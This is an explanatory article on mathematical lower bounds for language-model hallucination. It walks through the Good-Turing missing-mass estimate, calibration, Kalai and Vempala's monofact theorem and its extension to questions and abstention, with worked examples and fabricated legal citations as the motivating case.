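# Theoretical lower bounds on hallucination in language models, and what they imply for fabricated citations

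## What hallucination, calibration and a fabricated citation are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A notorious kind is a reference to a book, article or court case that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal judge fined lawyers $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited invented cases.

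Several theorems show that, under stated conditions, some rate of hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the best-known one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their opening paragraph mentions the lawyers' fine, the theorem's most famous illustration, but they also write that their analysis gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Explaining why takes a few definitions.

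### Language models and their training

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given some opening words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) Multiplying the next-word probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

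$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

The bar means "given". To generate text, a program draws the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

The same distribution can therefore predict text that people have already written or generate new text, and each use has a different standard of success. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good word for a phone's autocomplete to suggest after "tuna", but if a model writes such a sentence from scratch, the sentence is almost certainly false.

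Training has two phases. In the first, pretraining, a program runs through an enormous collection of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that comes next, and adjusts the model to give that word more probability in future. The penalty at each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With the figures above, the penalty is about 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 1.90 if it is "your". Pretraining lowers the average penalty, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss. Nothing in the procedure labels a sentence true or false. The resulting model is called a base model.

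Post-training is everything after that. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages:

- instruction tuning, on examples of instructions with suitable responses
- preference alignment, where people or another model pick the better of two responses and training makes the chosen one more probable
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where training favours answers that a program can check, as in mathematics

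These stages turn a text predictor into an assistant. They also move the model's probabilities away from the ones that pretraining fitted.

### Hallucination, abstention and two kinds of fact

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Gibberish is a different kind of failure because it isn't plausible. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that definitions of hallucination differ, and avoid the disagreement by studying an idealised world where every statement is clearly true or clearly false.

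A model can also abstain, by saying "I don't know" or declining to answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None named the Production Guild of Great Britain, which has those initials. Saying "I don't know" or asking for more context would have been an abstention. An abstention asserts nothing about PGGB, so it cannot be a hallucination, and for this reason OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable.

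The theory also separates arbitrary facts from systematic ones. That 572 is smaller than 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen that pair in training. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because no rule predicts it, so if it is missing from the training data, a model can't infer it from the rest. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph.

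An arbitrary fact can still be well known. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone's, but models seldom get it wrong, because so many texts repeat it. Whether a model gets an arbitrary fact right depends on how often the fact appears in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on the facts that appear there exactly once.

### Calibration

The idea of calibration comes from judging weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and if the forecaster's other percentages match in the same way. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses this example. Checking calibration requires a definite event to count, and *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, from the US National Weather Service, defines rain as at least a hundredth of an inch at a particular point within the forecast period.

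Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

For a model that answers questions, confidence corresponds to the forecast and a correct answer corresponds to rain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of its answers with confidence *p* are correct.

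Kalai and Vempala define calibration differently, because their theorem concerns a model that produces statements without being asked a question. They call such a model calibrated if the statements it produces with probability *z* occur, on average, with frequency *z* in the source of the training data. Because only the average has to match, a calibrated model can still produce many false statements. Suppose a model produces each of ten statements about somebody's lunch with probability 0.1%. One of the ten is true and appears in 1% of documents, while the other nine are false and appear in none. The average frequency across the ten is 0.1%, which matches the model's probability. The model is therefore calibrated on these statements, but when it produces one of them, the statement is false nine times out of ten.

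Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why pretraining would produce calibration in question answering without explicitly training for it. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer across a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the loss. With two possible answers, going from 70% to 60% cuts the average loss from about 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining minimizes loss, so a well-trained base model should have few such improvements left. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type remains. They assume that pretraining finds all of them, which they think is plausible when the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing one.

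They then tested the idea in more than 650 evaluations, using models from four families and four sets of mathematics and factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were no longer well calibrated on the mathematics questions, as the explanation predicts, since such a model cannot predict which answer it will reach before it starts reasoning.

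This is good evidence about base models, but it concerns right and wrong answers to questions. Kalai and Vempala's version of calibration compares a model's probabilities with the frequencies of statements in text, and they concede that measuring it may be intractable. Developers also have reason to break this condition. OpenAI found that post-training GPT-4 reduced its hallucinations but worsened its calibration, and Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" because they should not hallucinate. It is hard to learn from developers how far today's chatbots have moved away from calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

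### What a lower bound is

A lower bound is a proof that a quantity cannot fall below a given value if the stated assumptions hold. Here the quantity is the hallucination rate, roughly the share of a model's statements that are false.

There is a simple argument that every language model must err. Most models give every string of words some positive probability, including false strings, so they will eventually generate a false one. Kalai and Vempala accept this argument but set it aside because it doesn't establish how often errors occur. If all the false strings together had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being generated, errors would be too rare to notice. A lower bound is only interesting if it shows that the error rate must be high enough to matter.

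A toy example shows what such a bound looks like. If a model must give a birthday for someone whose birthday appears nowhere in its training data, and all 365 dates are equally likely, it will be wrong with probability 364/365, or about 99.7%, whatever its size or design. The bound no longer applies if the model can look the person up, or if "I don't know" counts as an acceptable answer.

A lower bound also does not limit how high the hallucination rate can go. Even if a theorem's lower bound is zero for some kind of fact, models may still get that kind of fact wrong very often, for reasons the theorem does not cover.

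### A case citation and four ways it can go wrong

American lawyers cite a case with a short formula that tells the reader where to find the court's opinion. Salisbury University labels the parts of this one in its library guide:

*Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994)

| Part | In the example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.* | The two sides |
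| Volume | 60 | The volume of the reporter, a series that publishes court opinions |
| Reporter | F.3d | The *Federal Reporter*, third series |
| First page | 913 | Where the opinion begins |
| Pinpoint page | 915 | The passage the writer relies on |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit (lawyers omit the court for Supreme Court cases) |
| Year | 1994 | When the court decided the case |

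Parts of this citation follow rules. F.3d indicates a federal appeals court, and volume 60 indicates the mid-1990s. The link between these two parties and volume 60, page 913, is an arbitrary fact. A model that has learned the rules can therefore produce a well-formed citation to a case that doesn't exist.

People often use "hallucinated citation" for any of four faults:

1. The case does not exist. This is a fabricated citation.
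2. The case exists, but a detail is wrong. Someone who writes 931 for 913 sends the reader to the wrong page of a real volume.
3. The quotation is invented. The case is real and the citation is correct, but the words in quotation marks appear nowhere in the opinion. Lawyers pin a quotation to its page, as Loewe, in *Legal Citation*, explains, so a reader at least knows where to look for it.
4. The case is real, but the writer misdescribes it. The *Texaco* court held that the company's photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use under copyright law. A brief that cites the case for the opposite holding contains a misdescribed citation, even if every number in it is right.

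Counting all four together will overstate how many cases models make up. The distinction also matters for the theory. A wholly invented reference fits Kalai and Vempala's model easily, because it is a plausible statement that happens to be false. They put references with small variations, such as in an author's middle name, in a "grey area" between fact and hallucination, and suggest leaving them out of the analysis. A misdescribed case fits even less well, because the false claim is about what an opinion says, which anyone who has the opinion can check.

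The narrow question for the theorems is therefore whether a model must state falsehoods about facts missing from its training data, and whether this is why it invents cases.

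## The bound from facts seen only once in training

How often a model must state falsehoods about facts missing from its training data depends on how much is missing. The missing facts can't be counted directly, but statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much is missing, and Kalai and Vempala based their theorem on that estimate.

### Estimating what the training data lacks

When someone samples animals of various species, the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next animal will belong to a species not yet seen. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals in the sample. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

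The same calculation works for facts in documents. Suppose ten documents each report one lunch:

| Lunch | Documents reporting it |
|---|---|
| Ana had soup at Marco's on Monday | 3 |
| Ben had a burger at Dot's on Monday | 2 |
| Carla had noodles at Ho's on Tuesday | 2 |
| Dev had a salad at Marco's on Tuesday | 1 |
| Ela had pie at Dot's on Wednesday | 1 |
| Finn had rice at Ho's on Friday | 1 |

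Three lunches appear exactly once, so the monofact rate is 3/10. The estimated missing mass, which is the chance that the next document reports a lunch that none of these ten mention, is therefore 30%.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives an intuitive reason why this estimate works. Suppose we remove one document from the pile and treat it as the next to arrive. Its lunch is missing from the other nine documents only if that lunch is Dev's, Ela's or Finn's. Repeating this with each document in turn gives a new lunch three times out of ten.

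The method works even if we don't know how many facts there are or which ones are common, but it assumes that the source stays the same and that each document is drawn from it independently. Web pages that copy one another violate the independence assumption, as do sightings of animals that move in herds.

The estimate is also reliable only for large samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it lies within $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/n}$ of the true missing mass, where *n* is the number of documents. At 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.007 for a million documents. For ten documents it is more than 2, which is useless because the missing mass is always between 0 and 1.

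*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a University of Pennsylvania course page, tests the estimate on transcripts of conversation. In the first 100,000 words, 2,748 words occurred exactly once, which predicts about 2,748 new words in the next 100,000, and the actual number was 2,510. Over the whole collection of more than 23 million words, the predictions were too low by an average of only about 14 new words per 100,000.

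Even a training set that covers much of the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates and that documents such as public meeting notes contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They add that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes.

This point about constant fractions is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the fraction of distinct entities, while the monofact rate divides by the number of documents. In the conversation transcripts, words that had occurred once made up 46% of the distinct words after 100,000 words and 41% after 300,000. Over the same range, the Good-Turing estimate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, and after 23.7 million words it was 0.08%. The monofact rate stays high only if new documents keep adding new facts, as posts about people's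 lunches probably do.

### The four assumptions

Kalai and Vempala imagine a source that produces documents at random. An algorithm trains a model on *n* of them, and the model then writes documents of its own, without a prompt. They assume that:

1. each document states at most one fact
2. the training data contains no errors
3. there are far more false statements than true ones
4. all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, which they call regularity

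The statements in question are all plausible and arbitrary, like the lunches, so systematic facts are outside the theorem.

Limiting documents to one fact mostly keeps the notation simple. Kalai and Vempala think the argument extends to documents with several, though they concede that the extra facts might make real models hallucinate less. Facts also overlap in practice. If Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten at Salumeria, and a model can infer this even if no document contains it.

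Because the result assumes error-free training data, it can't be explained by models repeating mistakes from the web. But the assumption also gives "true" an unusual meaning. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that a statement counts as a fact in this framework if the source could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a statement found nowhere in Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is true.

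False statements outnumber true ones. For example, 100 dishes and 1,000 restaurants allow 100,000 statements about what one person ate for lunch on a given day and where. If the person ate lunch once, 99,999 of those statements are false. Kalai and Vempala express this ratio with a parameter *s*, where there are at most $e^{-s}$ true statements for every false one. A larger *s* means that true statements are rarer, and here *s* is about 11.5.

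Regularity is the most important assumption and the least realistic. It has two parts:

- Every unseen statement has the same chance of being true.
- Every unseen statement has the same expected frequency in the source.

Both conditions are assessed after seeing the training data, so they do not require all facts to be equally common. For example, both hold if the true statements are drawn at random from a long list and then randomly made common or rare. The training data would then be no help in guessing which of the remaining statements are true.

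Real statements are seldom like this. The Pennsylvania course page gives the example of "eleven gaslights", a phrase that was missing from Google's index when its author checked, but was still far more likely to turn up later than a random jumble of the same letters. Even statements about lunches are not perfectly regular, because learning what Alexa Wilkins ate on Tuesday rules out every other lunch for Wilkins that day.

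Kalai and Vempala therefore allow some irregularity, which they measure with a number *r*. No unseen statement may be more than *r* times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and the same limit applies to expected frequencies. If the training data showed what was eaten at half of all lunches and gave no clue about the rest, *r* would be about 2. If many people ate the same lunch every day, *r* would be much larger and the bound would weaken, as it should, because a model could learn these habits and guess correctly.

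Under strict regularity, a model could hardly ever state a truth that its training data lacked, so it could make almost no discoveries, as Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. In science, however, existing data makes some untested hypotheses more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a set of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. They prove that the expected ratio of true to false statements among the candidates a model produces lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). Partial predictability therefore reduces hallucination but doesn't remove it. For example, if every candidate has a one in four chance of being true, the model should still produce three false ones for each true one.

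### The inequality

The simplest version of the theorem, Corollary 1 in the paper, holds for any training algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}_b - \frac{3}{\delta}\,e^{-s} - \sqrt{\frac{6}{n}\,\ln\frac{6}{\delta}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $g(H)$ | The hallucination rate: the probability that the model produces a false statement. *g* is the model's distribution over statements and *H* is the set of false ones |
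| $\widehat{MF}$ | The monofact rate |
| $\mathrm{Mis}_b$ | Miscalibration, from 0 (perfectly calibrated) to 1. It measures the mismatch between *g* and *p*, the distribution of statements in the source, and *b* is the number of groups used to measure it |
| $e^{-s}$ | The maximum number of true statements per false statement |
| δ | The chance that the inequality fails |
| *n* | The number of training documents |

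The probability 1 − δ accounts for randomness in both which statements are true and which documents end up in the training data. If the true statements were fixed, "any algorithm" would include one whose programmer had typed them all in beforehand, and it would never hallucinate. Because the theorem treats the true statements as random, an algorithm can learn about them only from the training documents.

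To measure miscalibration, put all the statements to which the model gives the same probability into one group. Within each group, replace every statement's frequency in the source with the group's average. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into this averaged one. (The version with *b* groups also puts statements with similar probabilities together.)

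Suppose the true missing mass is 0.3 and a model only repeats the six lunches in the table above, each with probability 1/6. Those lunches account for only 70% of what the source produces, so the model would have to move 0.3 of its probability to other lunches to match the source. This model never hallucinates, and its miscalibration is 0.3, equal to the missing mass.

Calibration here means matching the frequency of whole statements. Kalai and Vempala contrast this with trigram models, older models that predicted each word from the previous two. These were well calibrated on individual words but mostly wrote gibberish, so they seldom produced a plausible falsehood. Kalai and Vempala consider this one reason modern models hallucinate more than their predecessors.

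### Why the inequality holds

The proof tracks how much probability the model gives to *U* (for "unobserved"), the set of statements that were not in its training data. All the false statements are in *U*, because the training data contains only true ones.

**Step 1.** The missing mass, $p(U)$, is the total probability the source gives to *U*. The Good-Turing estimate implies that it is unlikely to be much less than the monofact rate. The square-root term in the inequality allows for sampling error.

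**Step 2.** A calibrated model gives *U* about as much probability as the source does. Let *q* be the source's distribution after averaging within groups. By the definition of miscalibration, the model's probability for any set of statements differs from *q*'s by at most the miscalibration, so

$$g(U) \ge q(U) - \mathrm{Mis}$$

Averaging can shift some probability from unseen statements to seen ones, but only within groups that contain both. If a group contains one seen statement and 999 unseen ones, averaging moves at most a thousandth of the unseen statements' probability. The loss could be large if a group contained many seen statements and a single unseen one that was common, because averaging would take away most of the unseen statement's probability. But under the assumption of equal expected frequencies, the many unseen statements share the missing mass equally in expectation, so none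 is expected to hold much of it. The expected loss from averaging is therefore at most $e^{-s}$.

**Step 3.** Nearly every statement in *U* is false. True statements are rare, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so each is true with probability at most $e^{-s}$. However the model spreads its probability over *U*, on average it assigns at most $e^{-s}$ of its probability to unseen true statements.

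**Step 4.** The losses in steps 2 and 3 add up to at most $2e^{-s}$ on average. Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity has probability at most $c$ of reaching its average divided by $c$. With $c = 2\delta/3$, the losses stay below $3e^{-s}/\delta$ except with probability at most $2\delta/3$. The Good-Turing estimate accounts for the remaining $\delta/3$ of the allowed failure probability.

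The proof does not use any property of neural networks. Next-word probabilities and a distribution over whole documents are statistically interchangeable, so the proof also does not depend on the model writing one word at a time, which some researchers have blamed for hallucination.

Calibration enters only at step 2, where it forces the model to say things that were not in its training data. Das and Srivastava separate this from the rest of the argument. They call the probability that a model gives to unseen statements its innovation rate, and prove a bound that does not mention calibration at all:

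$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

*K* is the maximum number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen statements. If *K* is a millionth of $|U|$ and δ is 0.01, at least 99.99% of the model's innovation is false. Making a model less calibrated therefore helps only if the model also says fewer new things. Under these assumptions, a model is certain to avoid hallucination only if it never goes beyond its training data.

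### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000,000 training documents and 200,000 facts that appear exactly once, so that the monofact rate is 0.20. There is one true statement for every million false ones, and δ is 0.01, so the inequality holds with 99% probability. The two small terms are

$$\frac{3 \times 0.000001}{0.01} = 0.0003 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln 600}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0062$$

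The last two terms together come to about 0.0065, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0065 = 0.1935. Real training sets are much larger, and Miao and Kearns write in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) that these two terms are negligible at realistic sizes. In practice, the bound is the monofact rate minus the miscalibration.

Miscalibration lowers the bound substantially. If it is 0.05, the bound falls to about 14%. If it is 0.20, the right-hand side is −0.0065, which gives no useful bound because a rate can never be negative. The model that only repeated what it had seen falls into this case. To avoid all hallucination in this example, a model needs miscalibration of at least 0.1935, enough to remove nearly all the missing mass from unseen statements.

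The result is also sensitive to the regularity assumption. Under the relaxed version, the term $3e^{-s}/\delta$ grows by a factor of *r*. The term becomes 0.03 if *r* is 100, which is tolerable, but 0.3 if *r* is 1,000, which exceeds the monofact rate and makes the bound vacuous.

Dropping the assumption of equal expected frequencies altogether weakens the bound more, because the same term then grows by a factor of *n*, from 0.0003 to 300. Reducing it to 0.01 would require about 30 billion false statements for every true one. That ratio may be reasonable for long, detailed statements, which can be wrong in many ways, but not for short ones.

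Das and Srivastava also prove a bound based on the missing mass that avoids both the factor of *n* and the assumption of equal expected frequencies, but it divides the missing mass by *K* + 1. This example has at least 200,000 true statements, so the bound is at most about one in a million. It shows that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination, though the guaranteed rate is too low to matter to users.

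The inequality also applies separately to different kinds of facts. Suppose 10% of training documents are posts about lunch, and half of these report a lunch that appears nowhere else. Kalai and Vempala guessed the figure of one half rather than counting real posts. The monofact rate for lunches is then 0.05, and a calibrated model must produce false reports of lunches in about 5% of its output. For other kinds of facts the rate may be close to zero, and Kalai notes in *When calibration goes awry* that it is small for references to papers. With ten kinds of facts, the two small terms in the worked example rise only from 0.0065 to about 0.010.

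### Why no much stronger bound is possible

Kalai and Vempala show that the bound cannot be raised well above the monofact rate for calibrated models in general. They describe an algorithm that is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than that rate.

The algorithm memorizes every fact in the training data and calculates the monofact rate. It then divides that much probability equally among all the unseen statements and the rest equally among the memorized facts. In the example of the ten lunch documents, if we ignore the possibility of a document that states no fact, each of the six memorized lunches gets 0.7/6, or about 11.7%, and all the unseen lunches together get 30%.

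Since the algorithm produces unseen statements at exactly the monofact rate, it can't hallucinate more often than that. It is also close to calibrated, because it gives only two probabilities, one for seen statements and one for unseen, so its miscalibration is at most the error in the Good-Turing estimate. In the worked example, its miscalibration is at most about 0.007 with 99% probability, and its hallucination rate is at most 20%. The lower bound for a perfectly calibrated model was 19.35%, which leaves little room for improvement.

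The algorithm would be a terrible language model, since it treats the most famous fact and the most obscure one as equally common, but the argument only needs it to exist. Its existence doesn't show that calibrated models generally do this well. A program that picks any plausible statement at random, true or false, is also perfectly calibrated, because it gives every statement the same probability and so has a single group with the right average, yet almost everything it produces is false.

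### What Kalai and Vempala conclude

In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala conclude that a model trained to predict text well may need post-training to stop it from hallucinating about arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in the training data. They expect that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy.

The theorem doesn't quite establish that pretraining leads to hallucination, because it assumes a calibrated model, while pretraining minimizes loss. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this gap with the example of a model changed to write only the word "yay" 99% of the time and its usual output the other 1%. The changed model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, for a whole document. That is small compared with the total loss on a long document, so a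 model can have nearly the best possible loss and still hardly ever hallucinate. The connection between pretraining and hallucination therefore depends on pretraining producing calibrated models, for which there is separate evidence. Kalai and Vempala leave open whether anyone can prove a similar bound from loss alone.

They also write that their result should "not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Post-training can make a model less calibrated, and the bound then permits a lower hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a model that always repeats the same false statement is badly miscalibrated and always wrong. The effect of post-training on hallucination depends on whether it takes probability away from unseen statements in particular.

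In a talk in December 2025, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. A model could reach zero by always abstaining, but the 2024 theorem is little help in deciding when a model should abstain, because in its setting nobody asks the model a question.

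## The bound extended to questions and to "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem does not cover answering questions or declining to answer, both of which chatbots do. Kalai and colleagues added both cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). A September 2025 OpenAI preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contains the same theorems under different numbers (Theorem 1 in *Nature* is Corollary 1 in the preprint).

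The proof also uses a new method, which compares writing true statements with recognizing them. It shows that a calibrated model that is bad at recognizing true statements must also be bad at writing them. Recognizing true statements is a classification problem, and computer scientists have decades of results on when classification fails.

### Using a language model to classify statements

Every plausible statement belongs either to the set of valid statements, *V*, or to the set of errors, *E*. The "Is it valid?" test requires labeling each statement valid or invalid. Half the time, the statement comes from the source of the training data, which is assumed to contain no errors. The other half of the time, it comes from *E*, with every error equally likely.

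Any language model can do this by labeling the statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. A machine that produced errors uniformly at random would give each one a probability of 1/|*E*|, so a statement is labeled valid when the model is more likely to produce it than that machine is to produce any given error.

Suppose there are 100 people, and the source states each one's birthday equally often. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The training data covers 80 of the people. A model gives each of those 80 birthdays the correct probability of 1% and divides the remaining 20% evenly among the 7,300 possible birthdays of the other 20 people. Each of those possible birthdays gets 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. Used as a classifier, the model accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects every possible birthday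 for the other 20 people. Its only mistakes are the 20 true statements it rejects. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

When the same model generates text, it writes about one of the 20 unknown people 20% of the time, and in those cases it gets the date wrong 364 times out of 365. Its hallucination rate is therefore 19.9%, about twice its misclassification rate.

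### The inequality

Theorem 1 generalizes this:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the hallucination rate and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate on the "Is it valid?" test. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| accounts for lucky guesses. In the example it is 100/36,400, or 0.0027.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. (In Kalai and Vempala's inequality the same letter stood for the chance of failure.) Let *A* be the set of statements that the classifier accepts, $\hat p$ the model's distribution and *p* the source's. Then

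$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

δ compares how often the model writes statements from *A* with how often the source does. The table applies the inequality to four models of the 100 birthdays.

| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound | Actual hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on the known birthdays, 20% on guesses | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| 90% on the known birthdays, 10% on guesses | 10% | 0.1 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
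| Known birthdays only | 10% | 0.2 | None | 0% |
| Every statement equally likely | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The last model has learned nothing, but its δ is zero. It accepts no statements, so *A* is empty and there can be no mismatch.

The proof deals separately with the statements above and below the threshold.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. The model produces each of these errors with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, while the test presents each with probability 1/(2|*E*|). They therefore add at least twice as much to the hallucination rate as to the misclassification rate.

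**Below the threshold.** Let *B* be the set of rejected statements, where the mistakes are the true statements. The source writes only true statements and supplies half the test, so these mistakes add *p*(*B*)/2 to the misclassification rate. We need to show that the model writes errors from *B* with probability at least *p*(*B*) minus the two correction terms. The model's total probability for *B* is at least *p*(*B*) − δ, because a mismatch on *A* implies an equal and opposite mismatch on *B*. At most |*V*| statements in *B* are true, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so it writes errors from *B* with probability at least *p*(*B*) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

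Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Unlike the 2024 result, Theorem 1 holds for every model and every error-free source, with no regularity assumption or failure probability. But we can't get an error rate from it without knowing how badly the model classifies. Correct spelling is easy to recognize, so the bound for spelling mistakes is close to zero, and good models rarely misspell words. The bound is substantial only for statements that the model can't classify, such as arbitrary facts missing from the training data.

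### Why pretraining makes δ small

The OpenAI preprint has a short argument for this. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a number *s*, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The average loss changes by

$$-p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - \hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

The slope of this expression at *s* = 1 is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, which equals δ up to sign. If δ isn't zero, some small change in *s* lowers the loss, so pretraining has not reached a minimum. For the second model in the table, moving the known birthdays from 90% back to 80% lowers the average loss by about 0.044.

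This partly closes a gap in the 2024 paper. Kalai and Vempala's "yay" model has a low loss and rarely hallucinates, but its loss is not at a minimum, because giving "yay" less probability would lower it further. The important condition is that training leaves no easy improvement of this kind.

Whether training produces calibration depends on the type of model. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much. They also gave an example where minimizing the loss fails to produce calibration. The outcome is certainly "no" at one end of a scale, certainly "yes" at the other, and a coin toss in between. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, which can't reproduce these three flat steps, and its best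 fit is badly calibrated. A large neural network can represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers.

The loss must also be at a minimum on new text, not just on the training data, because δ compares the model with the source. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated because they were trained until they fitted small datasets perfectly, which did not minimize the loss on new images. Language models train on so much text that lowering the loss on the training data is nearly the same as lowering it on new text.

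δ is also easier to measure than Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration, because it involves only one threshold. An auditor can take a sample of training text and a sample of the model's own output, and compare the shares that lie above the threshold. But this requires knowing the number of possible errors, which is simple for birthdays and much harder for open-ended text.

### Adding questions and abstentions

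To cover questions, the test picks a question and then presents either the source's response or a random wrong response to it. Theorem 2 gives the same inequality for this setting, except that the ratio |*V*|/|*E*| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question.

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts. The correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of every other question. The source answers a question *c* correctly with probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise responds "I don't know". Both responses are valid.

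The monofact rate becomes the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. An "I don't know" counts as an example but not as an answer. If one document gives a person's birthday and four others say that nobody knows it, the question is still a singleton. With at least 99% probability, any training algorithm produces a model with

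$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question *c*.

The proof first uses the Good-Turing method to show that the singleton rate is close to the missing mass, which is the chance that the next example answers a question the training data never answered. Training can't depend on the answers to these questions, so they can be treated as if they were picked at random after training. Suppose the model, used as a classifier, accepts 50 of the 365 possible dates for someone's birthday. It rejects the true date with probability 315/365 and accepts, on average, 50/365 of the false dates. Since the test is half true answers and half false ones, the expected misclassification rate is the average of these two fractions, which is one half. The result is the same however many dates the model accepts.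 Every model therefore classifies no better than a coin toss on questions with unseen answers, and doubling that rate gives the whole missing mass.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration, the bound depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples | $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ | Lower bound on errors |
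|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.193 |

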